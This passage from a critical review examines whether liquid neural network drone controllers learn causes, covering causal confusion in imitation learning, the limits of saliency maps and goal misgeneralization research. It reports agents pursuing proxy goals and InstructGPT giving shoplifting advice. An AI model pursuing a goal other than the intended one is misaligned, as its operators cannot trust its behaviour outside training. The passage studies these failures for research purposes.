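The forget gate depends on the current input and multiplies the old state, which is the kind of interaction that B measures. Vorbach and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that gates can count as "an implicit intervention" and that the causal properties of LSTMs are hard to prove because LSTMs have no direct relation to dynamic causal models. But elsewhere they state flatly that LSTMs "are not causal models". The lack of a proof doesn't support that claim, especially since the proof for LTCs would need little change to cover LSTMs.

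The proposition also doesn't cover the CfC, the liquid network that flew best. A CfC isn't a solution of the LTC's equation, and its update has no differential equation from which to derive B and C. Chahine and colleagues nevertheless apply the result to liquid networks in general, although the NCP is the only controller in their study that it covers.

### Two cues that always agree

A single neuron is enough to show that a network can satisfy Proposition 1 and still rely on the wrong thing. Let c be a signal from the target and b a signal from the background, and let the drive of an LTC neuron be

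f = σ(w1·c + w2·b).

Suppose that in every training frame b = c, because whenever the chair looms larger, so does the clearing it stands in. The drive is then σ((w1 + w2)·c), and only the sum of the two weights affects the output. If the expert's commands call for a sum of 2, then the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit the data perfectly. All of them also satisfy the proposition, since the equation is Lipschitz and the coefficients for the two signals are

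C = R·f(1 − f)·(w1, w2) and B = −f(1 − f)·(w1, w2).

A neuron that ignores the target entirely therefore counts as a dynamic causal model.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies. The two signals are identical, so both weights change by the same amount at every step. If both start at zero, they stay equal, and the background supplies half of the summed input. If they start at different random values, the difference between them never changes, so the neuron's reliance on the background depends partly on those starting values.

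The background can also dominate. Suppose its signal is twice as strong as the target's in training, so that b = 2c. Its weight then receives corrections twice as large and ends up twice as large. The background therefore contributes four times as much as the target, or four fifths of the summed input. To reach the same total as before, the weights have to be 0.4 for the target and 0.8 for the background.

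The table gives the neuron's resting value with τ = 1 and R = 1. When neither signal is present, the value is 0.33 for any weights.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Both signals, as in training | Target alone | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), trained with b = c | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| (1, 1), trained with b = c | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (0, 2), trained with b = c | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| (0.4, 0.8), trained with b = 2c | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

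A test can't distinguish these neurons if it keeps the two signals together. When the signals separate, the last neuron responds to the background alone almost as strongly as it did in training, and only weakly to the target. The example shows that a network can be causal in form without having learned the causes in the world. This problem isn't specific to liquid networks, because any neuron that adds up weighted inputs can fail this way, including those in an LSTM.

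Real cues seldom agree perfectly, and training can use the disagreements to tell them apart. But this can take a very long time if the disagreements are small. Suppose a linear neuron is trained to reduce squared error, and b equals c plus noise with a hundredth of c's variance. The correct solution is now to ignore b. Gradient descent finds the correct sum of the weights about 400 times faster than it finds the correct split between them, so a network can look fully trained long before it has stopped using the background.

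*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that even an arbitrarily complex neural network can't, in general, predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone. This is because different causal processes can produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to an intervention (*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning*, 2025). *The Causal-Neural Connection* builds networks that can draw causal conclusions in some cases by encoding constraints on the causal structure of the system under study, but an LTC is given no such constraints about the forest.

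### Causal confusion in imitation learning

This is also a practical concern for networks that learn from an expert. A controller trained on the car's recordings could learn to brake when the light is on. It would predict the recorded braking very well but fail to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. de Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and other researchers mostly call it causal confusion.

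They produced it deliberately in two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. One set of networks received the ordinary observations, and the other also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The previous action predicts the next one well because the expert often repeats actions, but it doesn't cause the next one. The two sets had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, and all of the networks had almost no error on recorded data they hadn't trained on. When they acted for themselves, those with the extra information either needed far more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's recorded moves better.

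Recurrent controllers are especially prone to this because their memory contains traces of what the expert has just done. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in a realistic video game. A controller given the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although the collision counts varied a lot. An expanding view is the same kind of cue for the drone, which could learn to fly forward whenever the view expands. A liquid network's memory carries this cue just as an LSTM's does.

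The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose leaves the choice of architecture open. They train one network to act under every possible guess about which variables matter. At each training step, a random mask hides some of the variables, and the network receives the mask as an extra input. After training, a user can choose which variables the network may use. The learner then tries different masks in the environment and records the total reward for each episode. A linear regression on these rewards estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, which avoids having to test every possible mask, of which there are about a billion for 30 variables.

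In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In two of the Atari games, Pong and UpNDown, the confused networks then performed as well as networks that had never seen the previous action. An alternative is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the masks disagree most. This also identified the causes in the two control tasks, but it didn't help in the Atari games.

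The method depends on each variable describing one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 reasonably separate numbers. They tested the method only in these fairly simple settings and left realistic ones to future work.

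It also depends on the kind of spurious cue. Once a learner acts for itself, it can no longer rely on the expert's previous action, so a few trial episodes show that this cue is spurious. But a drone flying in the training woods would still find the chair in its clearing every time, so a controller that aimed for the clearing would earn the full reward. Someone would have to move the chair or change the scenery to show that the clearing is a spurious cue.

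The remedy requires less in the later *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which intervenes only on the state in which each run begins and needs neither an expert to question nor a reward. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides a variable that influences the expert. It tests the method on two simple simulated systems, CartPole and Reacher. This method too needs separate variables. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) likewise combines observations with interventions, because observations alone limit which causal structures a learner can identify.

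Causal confusion also affects systems that learn their objectives. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which robots learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The learned rewards were causally confused in all three tasks, even with many comparisons.

### Whether the form could still bias learning

The developers could accept all of this and still be right that the LTC's form helps. Chahine and colleagues write that they were mainly interested in whether a network understands its task, not in "causality in the abstract". Their proposal that a liquid module biases the front end's image filters doesn't depend on Proposition 1. The two-cue neuron shows that many solutions can fit the data, and a bias of this kind could still make training more likely to find the right one.

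The LTC's equation contains a factor that could act as such a bias. When training passes a correction back through an LTC neuron to the front end, it multiplies the correction by R − x, the difference between the reversal potential and the state, which a leaky neuron's equation lacks. An LTC therefore learns little from a signal that arrives when its state is already close to R. This makes no difference in the two-cue example, because the factor scales the corrections for c and b equally. But if the target's and background's signals rise at different times, the factor could favour one of them.

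That would be a preference for signals with a certain timing, which would favour causes only in tasks where the causes happen to have that timing. A pilot who was really aiming for the clearing could also have produced the same recordings.

An experiment could test whether an architecture is biased towards learning causes or only towards a certain kind of signal. Researchers would train many copies of an LTC, a CfC, a GRU and an LSTM of similar size on data where the target and a background cue disagree in a small share of the frames. They would then show each copy the background cue alone and measure how many disagreements each architecture needs in training before it stops responding to that cue. Next, they would repeat the experiment with the cues swapped, so that the expert follows the former background cue. An architecture biased towards causes should need fewer disagreements than the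 others in both versions, whereas one biased towards a certain kind of signal should do well in one version and badly in the other.

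## What it means for a network to attend to the relevant features

The developers' other evidence that liquid networks pick up causes is a set of images. In the 2021 simulations, the NCP's saliency maps lit up on the red cube, and Vorbach and colleagues named "the agent's learned attention profile on the input images" as the cause of the drone's next move. Chahine and colleagues used maps of the same kind to judge whether each network understood its task. But the statement that a network "attends to the chair" could mean any of three things:

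- The chair is present in the network. Some of its internal numbers depend on where the chair is.
- The chair influences the action. If someone moves the chair, the commands change.
- Only the chair influences the action. If someone changes the trees or the light, the commands stay the same.

The claim that liquid networks "drop irrelevant features" requires the last of these, with an exception for obstacles, which a drone should notice. Saliency maps are mostly evidence for the weakest, that the chair is present. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied Interpretability* that finding information inside a robot's network does not show that the network uses it to make decisions.

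### How VisualBackProp makes a map

Both drone studies used VisualBackProp, a method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed for debugging self-driving cars. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. The grids usually get coarser from layer to layer. VisualBackProp combines them as follows:

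1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of every convolutional layer.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
3. Scale up the grid from the last layer to the size of the grid before it.
4. Multiply the two grids, place by place.
5. Scale up the result, multiply it by the next grid back, and repeat until the result is as large as the input image.
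6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

A pixel ends up bright only if filters in every layer responded around it. The idea is that the last layer has already discarded most of what doesn't matter but is too coarse to show outlines, which the early layers supply. The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for an established alternative that gave similar pictures.

The paper proves that the value the method gives to a pixel is proportional to

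(value of the pixel) × (sum over paths of the product of the activations along each path),

where a path leads from the pixel through the filters to the last convolutional layer. The formula contains no connection weights. The paper's own measure of a pixel's contribution does include them, and the authors argue that the difference is small when the filters are small. Even that fuller measure stops at the last convolutional layer.

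In the drone, everything that turns features into commands comes after that layer. Suppose the last layer has two filters, one that responds to the chair and one that responds equally strongly to a tree. The averaged grid is then equally bright at both places. The drone will fly to the chair if its recurrent module uses only the chair filter, and to the tree if it uses only the tree filter, but the saliency map is the same in both cases. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) makes a similar objection for ordinary networks, noting that VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers after the convolutions, so it is hard to say that the map shows what contributes to the output.

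Chahine and colleagues computed their maps on the front end alone. They reason that because the front end had the same design in every controller, the maps reflect what each recurrent module led its front end to extract. That reasoning is fair, but the maps don't show what the recurrent module then does with the features.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, who developed VisualBackProp, checked its maps against behaviour in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017). They studied PilotNet, a network that steers a car from single images. They shifted the highlighted parts of an image sideways while leaving the rest in place, then did the reverse, and measured the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted parts changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.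 The maps for PilotNet therefore marked regions that influenced its steering. Neither drone paper reports such a check.

The same study shows why a correct map may still not settle whether a network attends to the relevant features. PilotNet had learned to detect bushes along the edge of the road, which the NVIDIA team counted as a success because they are a subtle cue that an engineer might not have thought to program. The 2021 MIT News article used roadside bushes as its example of a cue that a self-driving car should not rely on. Whether bushes are a good cue depends on the roads the car will drive on later, which a map of the current image cannot show.

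### What the maps of liquid networks showed

In the 2021 simulations, the NCP's maps marked the cube whether it stood still or moved. Vorbach and colleagues report that the other networks' maps lacked this pattern on the static task, that the LSTM's maps were sensitive to lighting, and that the CT-GRU had not learned to attend to the cube it was chasing.

The CT-GRU's flight results fit poorly with the published VisualBackProp maps, which didn't highlight the cube. The CT-GRU came close to the NCP on the static target in clear weather and completed more than a third of its chases, and it's hard to see how a controller could follow a moving cube without using information about it. Either the published frames were unrepresentative or the CT-GRU used information about the cube that VisualBackProp didn't reveal. In both cases, a map that doesn't highlight the cube is weak evidence that the network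 didn't represent it.

The 2023 maps came from real flights. Chahine and colleagues report that, from the start of the flight, the liquid networks' maps responded to the chair much more strongly than the other networks' maps did. They support this with example images rather than a score over all flights, so a reader can't tell how large or consistent the difference was.

They also found that data augmentation "drastically improved" the maps of all the networks, making them stable and centred on the target. This makes the maps harder to interpret as evidence for the architecture. The artificial approach sequences would explain the improvement, since training on them strongly pushes any front end to encode the target's position, whatever recurrent module follows it.

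The other observation is that in two flights the paper illustrates, the LSTM's front end picked out the chair, but the drone lost it or flew toward a distractor. Since the LSTM could detect the chair without the chair controlling the flight, a bright chair in a liquid network's map doesn't by itself show that the chair controls the flight there.

Chahine and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's two parts had learned representations that didn't match, and that the parts of a liquid network are better aligned. This may well be true, but they infer the better alignment from the liquid networks' more reliable flight, so that inference isn't independent evidence that alignment made them more reliable. Measuring the alignment would require looking inside the recurrent module.

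### Maps and wiring in simulated driving

*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024), a driving study by some of the same developers, separates the neuron model from the wiring. It compares LTC neurons with ordinary fixed-speed leaky neurons, using both the four-layer NCP wiring and full wiring. The title refers to the two kinds of biological synapse that the researchers identify with these models. They trained five copies of each network on summer and winter recordings of human driving and tested them in a photorealistic simulator.

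The authors judged from example maps that the networks with NCP wiring concentrated on the road and its edges, while the fully connected ones also responded to irrelevant parts of the image. This held for both kinds of neuron. Ordinary leaky neurons with NCP wiring appear to produce a focus similar to the NCP's focus on the curbside and horizon, which Hasani called unique among AI systems in 2020.

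The table gives the share of 125 runs that ended off the road under the heaviest noise tested, which was not part of the training. The last column gives the average strength of the correlation between the neurons' activity and the road's curvature in summer.

| Network | Parameters | Off the road, summer | Off the road, winter | Correlation with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 1,833 | 11% | 1% | 0.66 |
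| LTC, full wiring, 19 neurons | 6,365 | 18% | 2% | 0.66 |
| Leaky, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 482 | 20% | 8% | 0.65 |
| Leaky, NCP wiring, 64 neurons | 1,828 | 5% | 3% | 0.57 |
| Leaky, full wiring, 64 neurons | 8,320 | 68% | 25% | 0.40 |

The fully connected leaky network did far worse than the rest, which is some evidence that the NCP wiring helps, although that network also had the most parameters. The leaky network with NCP wiring and about as many parameters as the small LTC performed as well as the LTC, within the range of chance. The fully connected LTC's maps extended into irrelevant parts of the image, but it never left the road when there was no noise or half as much noise, so such maps evidently don't always mean bad driving.

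The correlations, one of the few measurements taken inside the recurrent module, show that it contained information about the road's curvature. This isn't very surprising, since each network's task was to output that curvature. The correlations also don't show which part of the image the information came from.

Farsang and colleagues also measured how much the saliency maps changed when they added noise to the image. The LTC with NCP wiring had the steadiest maps. Steadiness is useful in a car, but it doesn't show that the network attends to the relevant features, because a front end that always highlighted the same irrelevant patch of roadside would also have steady maps.

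### What saliency maps miss

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

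Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a variant of Grad-CAM built on it failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, for instance, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the values were scrambled. An edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

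The study didn't include VisualBackProp, but part of the result follows from how the method works. Randomising a drone controller from the output backwards would start with the recurrent module, which would make the drone fly at random without changing the saliency map of a given frame.

Later, in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether maps reveal spurious cues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful but spurious cue. In the second, half of each had the watermark. In the third, none of the training pictures did. They trained 25 networks per setting, using five random splits of the data and five starting points for each split.

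The networks trained with the spurious watermark did rely on it. Their probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. But the maps hardly reflected this reliance. All five map-making methods assigned the watermark a lot of importance whenever it was in the test picture, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether it had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%.

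This is a problem for the drone maps, because a red chair on a green lawn is very conspicuous. Clark and colleagues didn't test VisualBackProp either, but its formula multiplies by the pixel value, and they found that bright watermarks received much less importance when the image format stored bright pixels as small numbers. A fair comparison would apply VisualBackProp to an untrained front end and check how much brighter the chair becomes in the map with training.

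Maps can also miss a cue that the network uses. In an experiment described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on an artificial patch and often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM, which had passed the sanity checks, can only highlight what is in the image, so it highlighted the sheep and not the missing patch that caused the mistake. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that the explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know in advance which cue to look for, especially for cues like a blurred background. Some of the methods also flagged cues that the network didn't use.

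The closest evidence to the drone case comes from agents that play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of such agents. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations drawn from saliency maps by changing the game. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall, the maps highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. When they moved the gap sideways, the highlighting didn't follow it reliably. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. They reset the score, froze it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent played worse to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same, and the changes in reward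 and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations but poor for confirming them.

It may be better to use saliency maps more carefully than to give them up. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) pools maps over a whole dataset and finds shortcuts that barely affect accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of several models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) combines maps with masking, an intervention that can follow up what the maps suggest. The drone team could have done something similar by reporting what share of each network's map fell on the chair in all its flights, although this would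 still have measured only the front end.

### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change one feature, hold the others fixed and measure how much the action changes. Let c be the target, b the background and π(c, b) the command the controller gives. The two quantities of interest are

effect of the target = |π(c′, b) − π(c, b)|,
effect of the background = |π(c, b′) − π(c, b)|,

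where c′ and b′ are altered versions. If the effect of the target is large, the target influences the action. To show that nothing else does, the effect of the background has to stay near zero for every irrelevant change one can think of, so a finite number of tests can support the claim but never quite establish it.

Zhang and colleagues automate a version of this for robots that follow written instructions. They blur random parts of the image, run the controller and record the squared change in its action. A region's score is the average change over all the trials in which it was blurred. They then calculate what share of the most influential regions lie on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractors. Controllers with a higher share tended to generalise worse. Unlike VisualBackProp, this method includes everything between the image and the action. However,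 the score can't show which property of a region the controller was using, because blurring a red chair, for example, weakens both its colour and its shape.

Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, tested the effects of colour and shape separately. They trained a robot arm's controller by imitation to pick up an object and put it in a container, then added other objects that matched the target only in colour, only in shape, or in neither. Without the added objects, the controller succeeded more than 98% of the time. With three objects of the same colour, it picked up the right one only 39.2% of the time. With two extra containers of the same shape, it still picked up the right object 97.5% of the time, but after picking and lifting it, put it in the right container only 33.9% of the time. The controller seemed to choose objects mainly by colour and containers mainly by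 shape, at least for the items used in the study. A single heatmap over the correct object would not have shown which property the controller relied on in either case.

The same experiments show that ignoring distractors isn't enough. The internal state of one improved controller, trained on images with distractors pasted in, barely changed when real distractors appeared. The internal state of another, which had also received a cropped picture of the target, changed about eleven times as much. Yet the second controller put the object in the right container every time it reached that step, while the first did so only 66.3% of the time. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to the second controller's better record of where the container was, which suggests that a network can lose relevant features along with irrelevant ones.

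The rotation and occlusion flights of 2023 were a partial test of this kind. Chahine and colleagues altered the chair and left the lawn as it was, and several networks' success rates dropped, which shows that the chair's appearance affected their flights. But turning a chair changes its outline and keeps its colour. The CfC's success rate fell only slightly when the chair was turned, which could mean that it recognised a chair from any side or that it was following something red. The black curtain hid half of the shape and half of the red at once, and it added a new object to the scene. The lawn and patio flights kept the chair and changed the background, but they changed everything in the background together.

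Success, which was also recorded on these flights, is a coarse measure of a distractor's influence. A controller can respond to a distractor for several seconds and still reach the chair in time. If a controller rarely reaches the chair even without a distractor, adding one can't lower its success rate much, which may be why the ODE-RNN seemed so resistant to the curtain.

The team could have run a sharper test without any flying by altering one object, instead of the whole frame, in the stress tests on recorded frames. In the artificial training sequences, the turn command was 0.01 times the target's distance from the centre in pixels, so moving the chair 20 pixels to one side should change the command by about 0.2. Moving the background 20 pixels behind a fixed chair should hardly change it. If moving the background changed the command by 0.05, the background would have about a quarter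 of the chair's influence.

The experimenters could repaint the chair blue in the recordings, replace it with a red box of the same size, or erase it, and then compare the commands of the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM. Because these controllers have memory, each altered recording would have to start from a reset state and keep the change in every frame. Atrey and colleagues warn that memory makes repeated interventions on recurrent agents unreliable.

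## Whether the tests show that the right goal was learned

A drone controller can ignore the trees, the brickwork and the glare and still fly to the wrong chair. That would be goal misgeneralization, which researchers have studied mostly in video games, where they can easily move a target away from the things that accompanied it during training. The drone flights did not separate the target in this way, which greatly affects what we can infer from their success rates.

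### What counts as goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if, after a distribution shift, it earns little of the intended reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward.

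To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes:

p_agent(path) = sum over goals R of p(path | R)·p(R),
p_device(path) = sum over fixed rules d of p(path | d)·p(d).

A device is a rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. When the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first number is larger than the second on average, and has lost its capability if the second is larger.

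They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the goal-seeking explanation fitted millions of times better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fitted slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers usually judge competence by watching what the agent does.

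Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they take to mean that it would do so after a little extra tuning. Its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They don't require the network to represent the goal internally, so the definition can apply to a controller with 19 neurons.

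One of their examples shows the difference between the two kinds of failure. An agent in a simulated world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far worse than an agent moving at random would have.

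In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits several goals. A badly specified reward is a different problem, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing and the system earns a high score by doing something the designer didn't want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation".

In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from good feedback or the feedback itself was faulty. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model might have learned to be informative when its trainers also wanted it to be harmless. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that answer, in which case the feedback was at fault.

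The term "goal misgeneralization" is also used too loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned a route to a fixed goal and got stuck when the goal or the surrounding lava moved. Getting stuck is a capability failure by either definition, unless the agent had gone to the goal's old location and stayed there.

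### Whether imitation learners can misgeneralize

The drones received no reward, so Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't strictly cover them. Shah and colleagues' definition does, because it requires only a score on the training data, and the squared difference between the network's commands and the pilot's is one. Shah and colleagues also give an example without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which the model evaluated an expression with two unknowns by asking the user for each value. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question.

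Robots that learn from demonstrations can fail in this way too. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, further trained a robot controller on demonstrations that always paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. In a simulator, three controllers trained on a large collection of robot data went to pick up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different parts of it. These controllers had probably not just broken down, since they were still performing another task.

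Imitation makes the intended goal harder to identify. The training score measures agreement with the pilot, but on the patio there was no pilot to compare the drone with. The designers' statement that the drone should reach a particular chair determines what counts as correct there. If the pilot had sometimes flown to other chairs in the training flights, the demonstrations would have been wrong, and a drone that copied this habit would not have misgeneralized.

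### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, though they picked it up slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels reached it much more often.

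Either "run to the right" or "run to the end wall" would explain this. To distinguish between these rules, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going.

The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, whether or not the coin was there. The two parts differed even though they shared image-processing layers and trained on the same reward. This is a good reason not to infer a drone's goal from what its front end detects.

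In a maze game, the agent was a mouse and the target was a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within an area around the corner during training didn't stop this until that area was fairly large.

Another version of the maze is closer to the drone's problem because both cues are visual. The agent's target in training was a yellow diagonal line, and in the test it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (102 runs), apparently following colour rather than shape.

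In the last game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest required a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

These tests reveal something about the goal because the target and the proxy call for different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this exact. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal:

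best policies for the proxy ⊆ best policies for the true goal.

Otherwise the level is distinguishing. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and one with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

They prove that a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than ε, a policy that always follows the proxy can still meet that standard. In their own mazes, training on a fixed mixture of levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two environments and about 1% in a third. They measured the agents' success at both the proxy and the true goal, so they could tell an agent that had learned the wrong goal from an incompetent one.

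None of these game experiments provides evidence about recurrent modules, because both groups removed the LSTM from the standard design they started with.

### A thousand agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original yellow-line test. The agent sees the maze reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, the line disappeared in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth, so the agent often couldn't have chosen the red line by sight.

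They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours, and the agent could reach either one without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, so they could train the same network many times. They changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels.

The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and recorded its skill and preference separately. Skill was the average number of steps to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object crossed an invisible one about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of mazes counted as a full preference for it.

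They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most went to the gem, as in the original experiment, and a few showed no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents went to the line and others to the gem, mostly without losing skill. Ramanauskas's shorter account on LessWrong, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement*, describes two fully capable agents, Agent-3016, which prefers the green line, and Agent-3472, which prefers the yellow gem. When the line was blue, the agents preferred the gem, but some lost much of their skill.

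The explanation seems to lie in how the image is stored. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers. It can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one of these. In the green grid, a green line looks much like the yellow line used in training, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the line. An agent that relies on the red grid detects only the gem. The two agents may differ only in the grid they use, even though their behaviour makes one appear to follow shape and the other colour.

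To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a plain black background, where a red line and a green line each appear in only one grid. The agents split roughly evenly between the two lines, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines explained 56% of the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line, a fairly strong but incomplete relationship. Agent-8894, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

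Another result contradicts the simple version of the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and looked for unusual behaviour across 11 tests. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. They trained another 200 agents on grey backgrounds, for a total of 1,012.

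The mazes were very simple, and the authors acknowledge that the agents may not have learned anything general from them. Still, the first 100 agents shared an architecture, a task and a training procedure, and capable ones among them ended up with opposite preferences. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an architecture determines the goal.

The colour grids also complicate the meaning of "fly to the red thing". In the network's input, a red chair is bright in the red grid and dark in the other two. A yellow chair is also bright in the red grid, so a drone that relied on that grid alone would be about as likely to fly to a yellow chair as to a red one. The multi-chair hike in 2023 included a yellow chair, and a drone that flew to it might have been following the red grid, even though no human observer would call the chair red.

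### What the drone flights tested

Changing the background mainly tests whether the controller's skill carries over to a new setting. On the campus lawn, "fly to the chair", "fly to the red thing" and "fly to whatever stands out most" would all have taken the drone to the same place. The CfC succeeded in 36 of 40 flights there, which a controller that relied on the trees or a particular clearing couldn't have done, but this doesn't rule out proxies that move with the chair.

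*Evaluating Domain-Shift Generalization of Liquid Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving* has the same limitation.

 

In that comparison, liquid networks trained on indoor driving with a small car transferred to full-scale outdoor driving substantially better than gated recurrent networks did. This is useful evidence about skill, but the test as described has no competing target for the car to steer towards, so it doesn't show whether the networks learned the right goal.

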